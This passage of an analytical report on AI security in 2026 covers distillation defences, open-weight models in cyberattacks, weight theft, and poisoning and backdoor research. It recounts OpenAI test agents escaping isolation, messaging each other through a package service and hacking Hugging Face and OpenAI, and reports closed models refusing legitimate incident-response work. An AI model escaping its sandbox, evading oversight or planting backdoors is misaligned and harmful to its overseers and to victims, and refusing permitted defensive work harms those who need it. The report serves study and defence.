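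An accuracy of 80% is a serious problem for an honest customer if the same model could do better. eSecurity Planet reports that US security agencies recommend changing responses only when a developer suspects malicious distillation. That would protect most customers, but those wrongly suspected would get worse answers and might not know why, whereas if the model refused, they would at least know that something had happened.

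Marking is a less intrusive countermeasure, in which the developer puts a faint statistical pattern in its model's text and later looks for it in a rival's model. Marking would not stop anyone from training on the text, but it might provide evidence that they had. Javaheri and colleagues warn that such patterns often disappear when someone rewrites the text. Distillers may rewrite it anyway to suit their student model, so the absence of a mark would be weak evidence that a rival had not trained on the text. Marking also does little against a rival that uses the frontier model only to grade its own model's work.

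### Testing defences after further training

Most studies of these defences train a student on the protected outputs, test it immediately, and count the defence as a success if the student does badly. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test because a real rival would usually continue training the student with reinforcement learning.

Their experiments with small models on mathematics problems support this. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone gave better accuracy than distillation alone, and using both gave the best accuracy. Distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the student more likely to solve them on the first attempt. A defence may therefore give little lasting protection if the student can still find an occasional solution.

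The researchers first tested antidistillation sampling on a student model with 0.5 billion parameters. They used three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. All three hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, however, students trained on text from the two milder settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered text, and better than one that had never learned from the teacher.

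The strongest version had a lasting effect, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial model, so on this evidence the method isn't practical.

#### Whether summaries protect reasoning

The more important result concerns summaries, because developers already rely on them. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak open model to reconstruct approximate reasoning from summaries and final answers, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reconstructed reasoning. They tried this with an open teacher model and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6.

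With the open teacher, the student initially did worse than one trained on the full traces, but after reinforcement learning the two performed essentially the same on the harder problems. The results for Claude and GPT were similar. For Gemini, the researchers had no full traces to compare with, because Google had already fixed the weakness they used to extract traces.

OpenAI's own results were somewhat different, because exact traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning when the students had the largest budget. There are several possible reasons. OpenAI used a much stronger teacher and long hacking tasks, where the details left out of a summary may matter more than in a school or competition maths problem. It also gave its students only a small amount of reinforcement learning, and more might have closed the gap. Its second student learned from the visible material without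 any reconstruction.

Both studies found that a student model can learn a lot from what developers already show their customers. The evidence that summaries offer no protection is weaker, because it comes from small models and one subject. Summaries probably still slow a rival down near the frontier, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. A useful test would continue reinforcement learning until the student models stop improving.

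Javaheri and colleagues think that defences which examine many related requests together are more promising. In September, they judged that developers probably used these only to find campaigns after they had happened. Anthropic's claim of bans within two hours suggests that the delay has shortened. This approach is also more likely to work against grading, because a rival still has to send many requests even if it never asks for reasoning.

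### What honest users lose

Hiding reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check a model's work. If an AI agent deletes a file that a programmer needed, the programmer might learn from the full reasoning that the agent mistook it for a temporary file, but from a summary only that the agent tidied the folder. Researchers have the same problem when they want to know whether a model noticed a risk and went ahead anyway.

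Replacing full reasoning traces with summaries does lose information, but the loss is easy to overstate because even a full trace can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Summaries can also protect users by keeping passwords and access keys that appear in the reasoning from leaking.

Removing steps from the answer itself would be much worse for users. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a mathematical proof. A distiller could train a model on the proof's steps, but the researcher needs them to check that the proof is correct. Developers that compete for customers are unlikely to make their answers less useful in order to prevent distillation.

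As a compromise, developers could show full traces only to vetted researchers and companies. This would help the people with the strongest reasons to inspect a model, but the vetting would have to be much better than it has been so far. Developers might offer such access through their research, education and start-up programmes, which, according to Anthropic, distillers exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

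## Open-weight models in real cyberattacks and in defence

By late 2026, investigators had described several attacks that used open-weight models, mostly for routine work such as scanning networks and trying published exploits. There is little evidence that the models changed the outcome of these attacks, but such evidence would be hard to get because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

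### Documented attacks

In the most detailed public case, the model failed. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found the working files of a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who sent orders over Telegram to an agent running on DeepSeek. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent worked alone after receiving one task. It found 84 servers running a program with a known flaw, but only one looked vulnerable, and that server's settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared other products and chose n8n, a workflow tool running on about 647,000 exposed servers. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 in China and found three running vulnerable versions, but it couldn't get in because the relevant web forms required a login.

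The hacker had more success attacking manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other servers. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that these manual attacks also used known flaws.

Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to breaking in, because servers with weaker settings would have let it in. That is plausible, but finding such servers was part of the agent's job. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting analysis in minutes. That estimate seems too high, because the agent compared ten groups of products and probed about 40 addresses, which a person with ordinary scripts could probably do in a day or two.

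The hacker used DeepSeek's own API rather than running the model privately, so the published weights made no direct difference, though DeepSeek's weak safeguards probably helped. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests from an account it linked to the campaign and then disabled the account.

State-backed groups in China use DeepSeek too, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which obtained scripts and logs from some of their operations. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes three of these groups. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits, and Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 IP addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

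TeamT5 says such groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving work to AI. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of more staff or new orders, and more attacks need not mean more successful ones. Hackers were automating some of this work long before they had AI agents. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes QScan, a scanning platform built by Chinese contractors, which spread its work over many machines without an AI agent directing it.

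TeamT5 had not recorded any attacks using Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. If that's right, hackers doing routine work care more about price and weak safeguards than about using the most capable open model.

A more successful attack hit Taiwan's government in early July 2026. Lee reports that over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream, which analysed the attack, called it the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. The attackers built their tool from two open-source agent frameworks, but these can run both open and closed models, and Dream could not determine which model was used.

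Researchers from Google and Accenture said at a security conference in August that attackers were turning to open-weight models to avoid the restrictions on closed ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Their impression deserves some weight because both companies investigate many intrusions, but it doesn't show how common the practice is.

### Why counts of known cases mislead

A company that runs a closed model can see what its customers ask. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and to research intrusions. Google's safety systems detected this activity, and the company disabled the group's accounts and other assets. Anthropic could report that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against 30 organisations in September 2025, because the hackers were using its service.

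Nobody has a comparable view of how attackers use models they run privately. Developers of hosted Chinese models may see misuse but, according to Lee, do not report it.

Outsiders therefore often depend on attackers' mistakes. Unit 42 found the Zhuhai hacker because the AI agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the whole operation. Other researchers found thousands of a small Chinese company's screenshots on a public shared drive and learned from them how the company used ChatGPT to develop hacking tools. A careful group that runs its own model and cleans up afterwards may never appear in a report, so the known cases probably make attackers look less competent than they are.

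A hypothetical example shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose 1,000 hackers use closed models and another 1,000 run open models privately. If developers detect 30% of the first group and investigators find 1% of the second, the public record will contain 300 closed-model cases and ten open-model cases. If private use then doubles, the record will still contain 15 times as many closed-model cases as open-model ones. If developers detect 60% of the hackers using closed models, misuse of those models will appear to double even though only detection has changed.

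Counts can also exaggerate the use of open models. Reports may describe an attack as using an open-weight model when the attacker only sent requests to DeepSeek's servers, as in the Zhuhai case. Criminals also lie about which models their products use. The sellers of a hacking service called Xanthorox claimed it ran on an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

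An outsider could easily misjudge what kind of model was behind an attack. When Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's escaped test agents.

The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence about how many attackers use open models, and a poor basis for comparing open models with closed ones. Detailed cases are more useful because they show what a model did and where it failed.

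### Whether ordinary hacking needs a frontier model

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting frontier models will achieve little, because ordinary hacking no longer requires one. His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS, which examined his files, found that he often gave vague instructions and let Claude look for weaknesses, write exploits and collect data. Neither model was at the frontier by June 2026, and Uren thinks the hacker could have done as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally.

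Uren doesn't cite a test of Qwen on this kind of work, but the general claim is plausible. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which is newer than either model the hacker used. Open models do less well at long attacks, but these attacks were only partly automated, so the hacker could step in when a model got stuck.

In more than 1,000 sessions in this case, the closed models' safeguards rarely flagged policy violations. GPT-5.2 flagged one and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren concludes that a model can't distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate security work without more information about the user, and that governments should concentrate on improving defences.

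This is a good argument against relying on refusals to stop routine hacking. It is a weaker argument against withholding a model from the public altogether, because an attacker without access to the model can't get around its refusals.

Anthropic argues that restricted models are still ahead of the rest on the most difficult exploits. Its *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says Mythos Preview was the only model in its test to take full control of a system, and the first to consistently break through the protections that isolate programs in modern browsers and operating systems. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of 41 attempts, which supports this claim. But GLM-5.3 later came close to Mythos Preview in another Anthropic test, so the lead may have lasted only four or five months for some kinds of exploit.

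Finding flaws is less exclusive to frontier models. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), its programme for giving restricted models to defenders, reports that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. State of AI, an industry digest, reports that the security firm Aisle reproduced Mythos Preview's discoveries with older, cheaper public models. This result would be less impressive if the testers already knew which code to examine.

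In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed a real attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's developer. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

Uren and Anthropic are mostly discussing different attacks. Keeping Mythos Preview private does little to protect a company that has not fixed a well-known flaw, because attackers can download an exploit and use an older model or none. It could help a lot against flaws that only the newest models can find and exploit, provided defenders fix them before an open model can do the same.

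### Trusted access as preparation time

A trusted-access programme gives vetted users capabilities that a developer withholds from the public. It is meant to let defenders use a new model first, so they can find and fix flaws before others have similar capabilities.

Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* on 7 April 2026. It gave eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop.

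OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, includes the GPT-6 Sol Daybreak model that Vals tested. According to Uren, OpenAI also works with the security firm Trail of Bits to secure open-source software, in a project called Patch the Planet.

How much protection a programme like this gives depends on when users install the fixes. Start the clock when vetted defenders receive the new model. Let L be the number of months until an open model can find and exploit the same flaw, and T the number of months until everyone has installed a fix. The flaw is then exposed to users of that open model for:

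exposure = max(0, T − L)

Suppose defenders find a flaw in the first month and everyone has the fix by the end of month six. If the open model lags by four months, the flaw is exposed for two months (6 − 4). If it lags by seven months, everyone has the fix a month before it arrives. The table gives the exposure, in months, for other dates.

| Everyone has the fix by | Lag of four months | Lag of seven months |
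|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Month 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Month 12 | 8 | 5 |

Delays in finding the flaw also add to the exposure. If defenders find it in month three and then need five months to get the fix to everyone, they finish in month eight and the exposure is one to four months.

The calculation can overstate the danger, because attackers may need weeks to find the flaw even after they have a capable open model. It can also understate the danger, because a published fix shows attackers what changed, and building an exploit from a fix is easier than finding the flaw without one. Attackers with a weaker model might therefore succeed against people who are slow to update, before an open model matches the restricted one.

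The available figures suggest a tight schedule. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If Moody's is measuring how long organisations take to install an available fix, producing and installing a fix takes about three and a half months in total. That leaves between half a month and three and a half months to find the flaw, confirm it and report it to the software's maintainers.

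### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Checking and reporting flaws has taken much longer than finding them. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Human reviewers had examined 1,752 of these serious flaws and confirmed 1,587 as real. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

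Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's public ledger of such flaws since then. The table compares his figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) with his later figures, reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| Status | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
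| All findings Anthropic claims | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Listed but not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about 0.6% of the flaws Anthropic said it had found and 4% of those it had reported to them. The two-week average from May is therefore misleading, because it presumably covers only flaws they had already patched.

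The ledger also understates what the programme has achieved. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings in September, about twice as many as the ledger, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Anthropic says some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Organisations that fix their own code also don't depend on this process. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than the ledger's total for all open-source projects. Companies using an Anthropic security tool with the public model Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

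CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives a much larger figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws that Glasswing partners found between April and July. That number comes from a survey of some partners and counts flaws whether or not they have been fixed.

Open-source projects are slower largely because they depend on volunteers, who have to decide whether each report describes a real flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 of them, confirming six as low-severity flaws and finding that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Among the findings in Garrity's September data that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. So the backlog is probably less dangerous than its size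 suggests, but maintainers still have to read the reports to find the important ones.

In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It has launched a scanner that lets maintainers request and assess findings themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. This gets information out faster but leaves volunteers to check it. Funding people to do that work might help more. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, and SecurityWeek says the grants will support patching as well as scanning.

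Trusted access gave defenders of open-source software time that they largely failed to use. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Glasswing began, and in early September the ledger listed only about 9% of reported flaws as fixed. Nobody has shown how many of the remaining flaws GLM-5.3 could find or exploit. Garrity says attackers are exploiting almost none of the publicly catalogued flaws from the project. That is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence about the flaws Anthropic has not yet made public.

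### Hugging Face's use of an open model

An organisation also needs AI help after an attack has begun, when it has no time to apply for a trusted-access programme. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026. The language models it already used to sort through security alerts had helped it detect an intrusion, and it then had to work out what the attackers had done from more than 17,000 recorded events.

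The company first tried closed models through their commercial APIs. Fortune (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The logs contained real attack commands and exploit code, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. Agents using the model reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, identified traces that could reveal further intrusions, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, but it didn't compare GLM-5.2's work with that of another model or a human team. Still, the case is good evidence that an open model somewhat behind the frontier can be useful in an emergency.

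Running the model privately also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send another company the stolen credentials referred to in the logs.

#### What the refusals cost

The hacker in Addis Ababa had ten of more than 1,000 sessions flagged, while Hugging Face had much of its legitimate work refused. They used different models several months apart, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits Uren's point that the text of a request is a poor guide to who is asking. A criminal can ask for one plausible step at a time, whereas an incident responder has to submit the attack itself, including all its malicious code.

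Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. That seems right, because Anthropic could allow more requests from people it has vetted without allowing them from everyone. In October, Anthropic began offering vetted security teams a "Defense" tier that covers incident response and malware analysis. The tier addresses the problem directly, but only for organisations that apply before they need it.

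ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that access lists will always leave out some victims because nobody knows who will be attacked next. Hugging Face, for example, did not fit Glasswing's categories when it was attacked. OpenAI has since invited it into a similar programme, but that doesn't help the next victim. ORF Middle East adds that most developing countries have no route into Glasswing, and concludes that they should build their national defences on open-weight models.

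There is a strong case for using open models to analyse sensitive logs or look for common flaws in an organisation's own code. Open models did well at looking for such flaws in A Security's test. A model that can find a flaw but not exploit it is still of some use to a defender, since finding the flaw may be enough to fix it. But open models are less likely to find the most sophisticated flaws, so defenders who use only open models would depend on others with better models to find and report those flaws.

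Hugging Face's own, more modest advice is that defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an attack. A large technology company can do this easily, but a hospital may not have the hardware or the staff. The hospital could arrange in advance to use an open model through a hosting company, but would then have to trust that company with its logs.

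## Attacks on AI companies: stolen weights, poisoned data and tampered models

AI companies supply tools to defenders, but they are also targets. An intruder may want to copy the weights of a company's closed model. Other attackers can act without breaking in, by planting text where the company collects training data or by publishing a tampered open-weight model and waiting for the company to use it.

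### What a weight thief gains

To use a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the costs of training and running a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities the developer never offered to the public, without the safeguards that run outside the model. Distillation gives a rival only an approximation of the model, but it doesn't require a break-in, so a rival willing to violate terms of service may still prefer it.

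Stolen weights also become less useful over time. If open models match frontier hacking ability after four to seven months, a thief who only wants the weights for hacking gains a lead of about that length. A rival developer could gain more by training the stolen model further, or by stealing the methods used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such methods. A person could pass on some methods in a brief conversation, which makes them harder to protect than weights, which are a single large set of files.

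Leading models have escaped before. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and staging an armed break-in. It also defines security levels. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to stop, and includes the defences from the levels below.

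| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, software updates, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
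| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers |

Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. A company can encrypt its weights and still lose them if an employee sells access.

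RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top ones. Some thought the level 3 defences would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a state made a top priority. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements for level 5.

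RAND's ratings reflect what each kind of attacker could do in 2024, so open-weight models could make the lower levels less protective than they were. A criminal group using a model like GLM-5.3, which built working exploits in Anthropic's tests, might now manage technical attacks that once required a team of specialists. The model would help much less with bribery or physical access. IFP, a US think tank, also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. A company that could stop criminal syndicates in 2024 may therefore need better defences to stop them now.

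#### Access controls and output limits

The simplest way to make theft harder is to let fewer people reach the weights. RAND recommends that researchers work through software that lets them use a model without copying it. Some of its experts wanted to cut authorised access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They agreed much more about confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights even while they are in use, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production.

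A company can also limit how fast data leaves its servers. The time needed to copy the weights is:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ output rate

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy them in about five and a half hours. A limit of one megabyte per second would stretch this to 23 days and give defenders much more time to notice. That rate is still plenty for a server that sends only text.

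RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be very effective and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would fail and obstruct legitimate work. How well they work probably depends on how a company applies them. If each server had its own limit of one megabyte per second, a thief who controlled 400 servers could copy a different part of the weights from each and finish in under an hour and a half. A limit on the whole system would help more, though it would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

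#### What developers say they meet

Outsiders have very little information about how well AI developers protect their model weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers' positions on RAND's scale are not public and offers a personal estimate instead. The speaker also says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. A company that allows this does not meet RAND's level 2. The talk is undated and the speaker predicts that the practice will become rarer, so the talk may no longer describe the leading developers.

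RAND's level 2 already requires outside security reviews, but the public can't tell whether a company passed a private review. Until developers publish independent audits against a common standard, their claims to be secure against state hackers deserve little weight.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face breach

The best public evidence of what AI agents can do to an AI company's infrastructure comes from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's closed models carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. No open-weight model was involved in the attack, but Hugging Face used one afterwards to investigate it.

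According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet, but the models could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

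In May, agents began using this service to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on 27 June and decided the test could continue. By early July, the agents had taken administrator control of the service. After it crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet through another, previously unknown flaw.

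The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test. They found access keys that its users had accidentally exposed online, and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

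OpenAI did not connect its models to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. One replaced a trusted component in the package service with its own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran it. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found keys left over from the earlier activity and took control of part of OpenAI's research computing environment. They also obtained credentials for OpenAI's system for managing secrets. The agents were trying to pass a test, but someone trying to steal weights would want similar access.

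The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence of what outside hackers could do than the attack on OpenAI, because the agents attacked Hugging Face from outside. They started inside OpenAI's network with working credentials for the package service, which made them more like insiders. Repeating the Hugging Face attack with an open-weight model would require one about as capable and persistent as OpenAI's research model, and enough computing power to run many copies.

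Outside experts checked part of OpenAI's account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the agents' later attack on OpenAI's research environment. It also excludes earlier warning signs, which the company failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

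OpenAI has since removed the package service from this test environment and blocked all outgoing network access, at least initially. This is the right kind of isolation for such tests because the original barrier depended on software that the agents could attack.

None of the documented attacks that used DeepSeek's models is a confirmed intrusion into a frontier AI developer. Those attacks, including the ones by the Zhuhai hacker and the groups TeamT5 tracks, had other targets. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to use the models against a frontier developer, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

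### Poisoned training data

Frontier developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, which anyone can add to. An attacker may add text that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

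With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it did not work. A possible explanation is that the extra clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example.

The study's attack needed only 250 poisoned documents, which makes attacking a large model look far easier than if an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and controlling 0.1% of those would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

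A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker gains little from it. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. Souly and colleagues' result may not hold at the frontier, because Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested.

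#### A more harmful backdoor

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a command the attacker chose. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the original training data, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command.

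When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack worked on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model (4 billion parameters). It worked on 51.9% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. Each prompt had 32 attempts, so a success rate as low as about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure.

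The two studies measured different things, and "250 documents" is a poor estimate of how many the more harmful attack needs. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When they used 2,500 with the rare trigger, the attack worked on just 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They did not try the more effective trigger with so few documents. The main reason for concern about frontier models is that success rose with model size, though results from three small models can't establish how far that trend continues.

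Open-weight models make the larger attack affordable. Writing the 100 million tokens in the main experiments would cost no more than $500, based on RAND's 2024 estimate of the cost of running a model. An open model isn't essential, since Hu and colleagues used Claude to write their documents, but running one privately avoids the risk that a developer will notice.

Getting the text into the training data may be harder. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of one common training dataset. That is more than Hu and colleagues needed, but a developer might filter out some of the poisoned text.

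#### Provenance and limits on actions

A filter has to remove nearly all the poisoned documents to stop an attack that needs only a few. If an attacker plants 2,500 and the filter removes 90%, the remaining 250 would have been enough for the gibberish backdoor.

Provenance records can help when filters miss poisoned documents. A developer that records where and when it collected each document can give less weight to anonymous or recently changed pages, and when it finds one poisoned document, it can look for others from the same source. But a strict preference for established sources would exclude many small websites and some of the little text available in neglected languages.

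Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do. The developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only certain commands, and ask a person to approve risky ones. These measures work even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, and they also protect against prompt injection. They would do less against a backdoor that only changes what a model writes, such as one that makes it answer harmful requests.

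### Tampered open models

A frontier developer may use other companies' open-weight models to filter documents, write training examples or grade answers. An attacker who publishes a tampered model might therefore influence the developer's system without direct access to it.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests and the clean model scored 58.3%, a difference too small to raise suspicion.

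*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless example in Gaperon-8B, an open model that normally continues English text in English but switches to French after a certain Latin phrase.

A company that trains a tampered model further may weaken the backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean supervised training reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the rate was 44% after reinforcement learning. A second backdoor, designed to last, still worked 81% of the time. In this version of the experiment, some of the attacker's training data overlapped with the company's, which may have made the second backdoor look more durable than it would usually be.

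#### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, and it sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

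Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a matrix that describes how the base model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, a step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

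Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input is about, so the student does not move away from the teacher's trait and usually moves at least slightly towards it. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments mostly support the condition but suggest it isn't absolute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences through numbers between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated open models. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found weak transfer between different small models. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, the student's preference exceeded that of every untreated student in 97% of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their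 starting weights and the order of their training data, it did so in 19% of runs, typically by less than one point.

A developer that trains its own model from scratch therefore has some protection against hidden traits in another company's data. CTGT did not find DeepSeek's selective answers in gpt-oss, which is consistent with this. A company that fine-tunes an open model on data from a tampered copy of the same model has much less protection.

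Ordinary prose may carry traits between unrelated models more easily than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that worked across models and survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example. They recommend also auditing the trained model and examining its internals. The danger to frontier models is still uncertain, because most of the other experiments transferred harmless preferences and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle.

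#### Scanning and isolation

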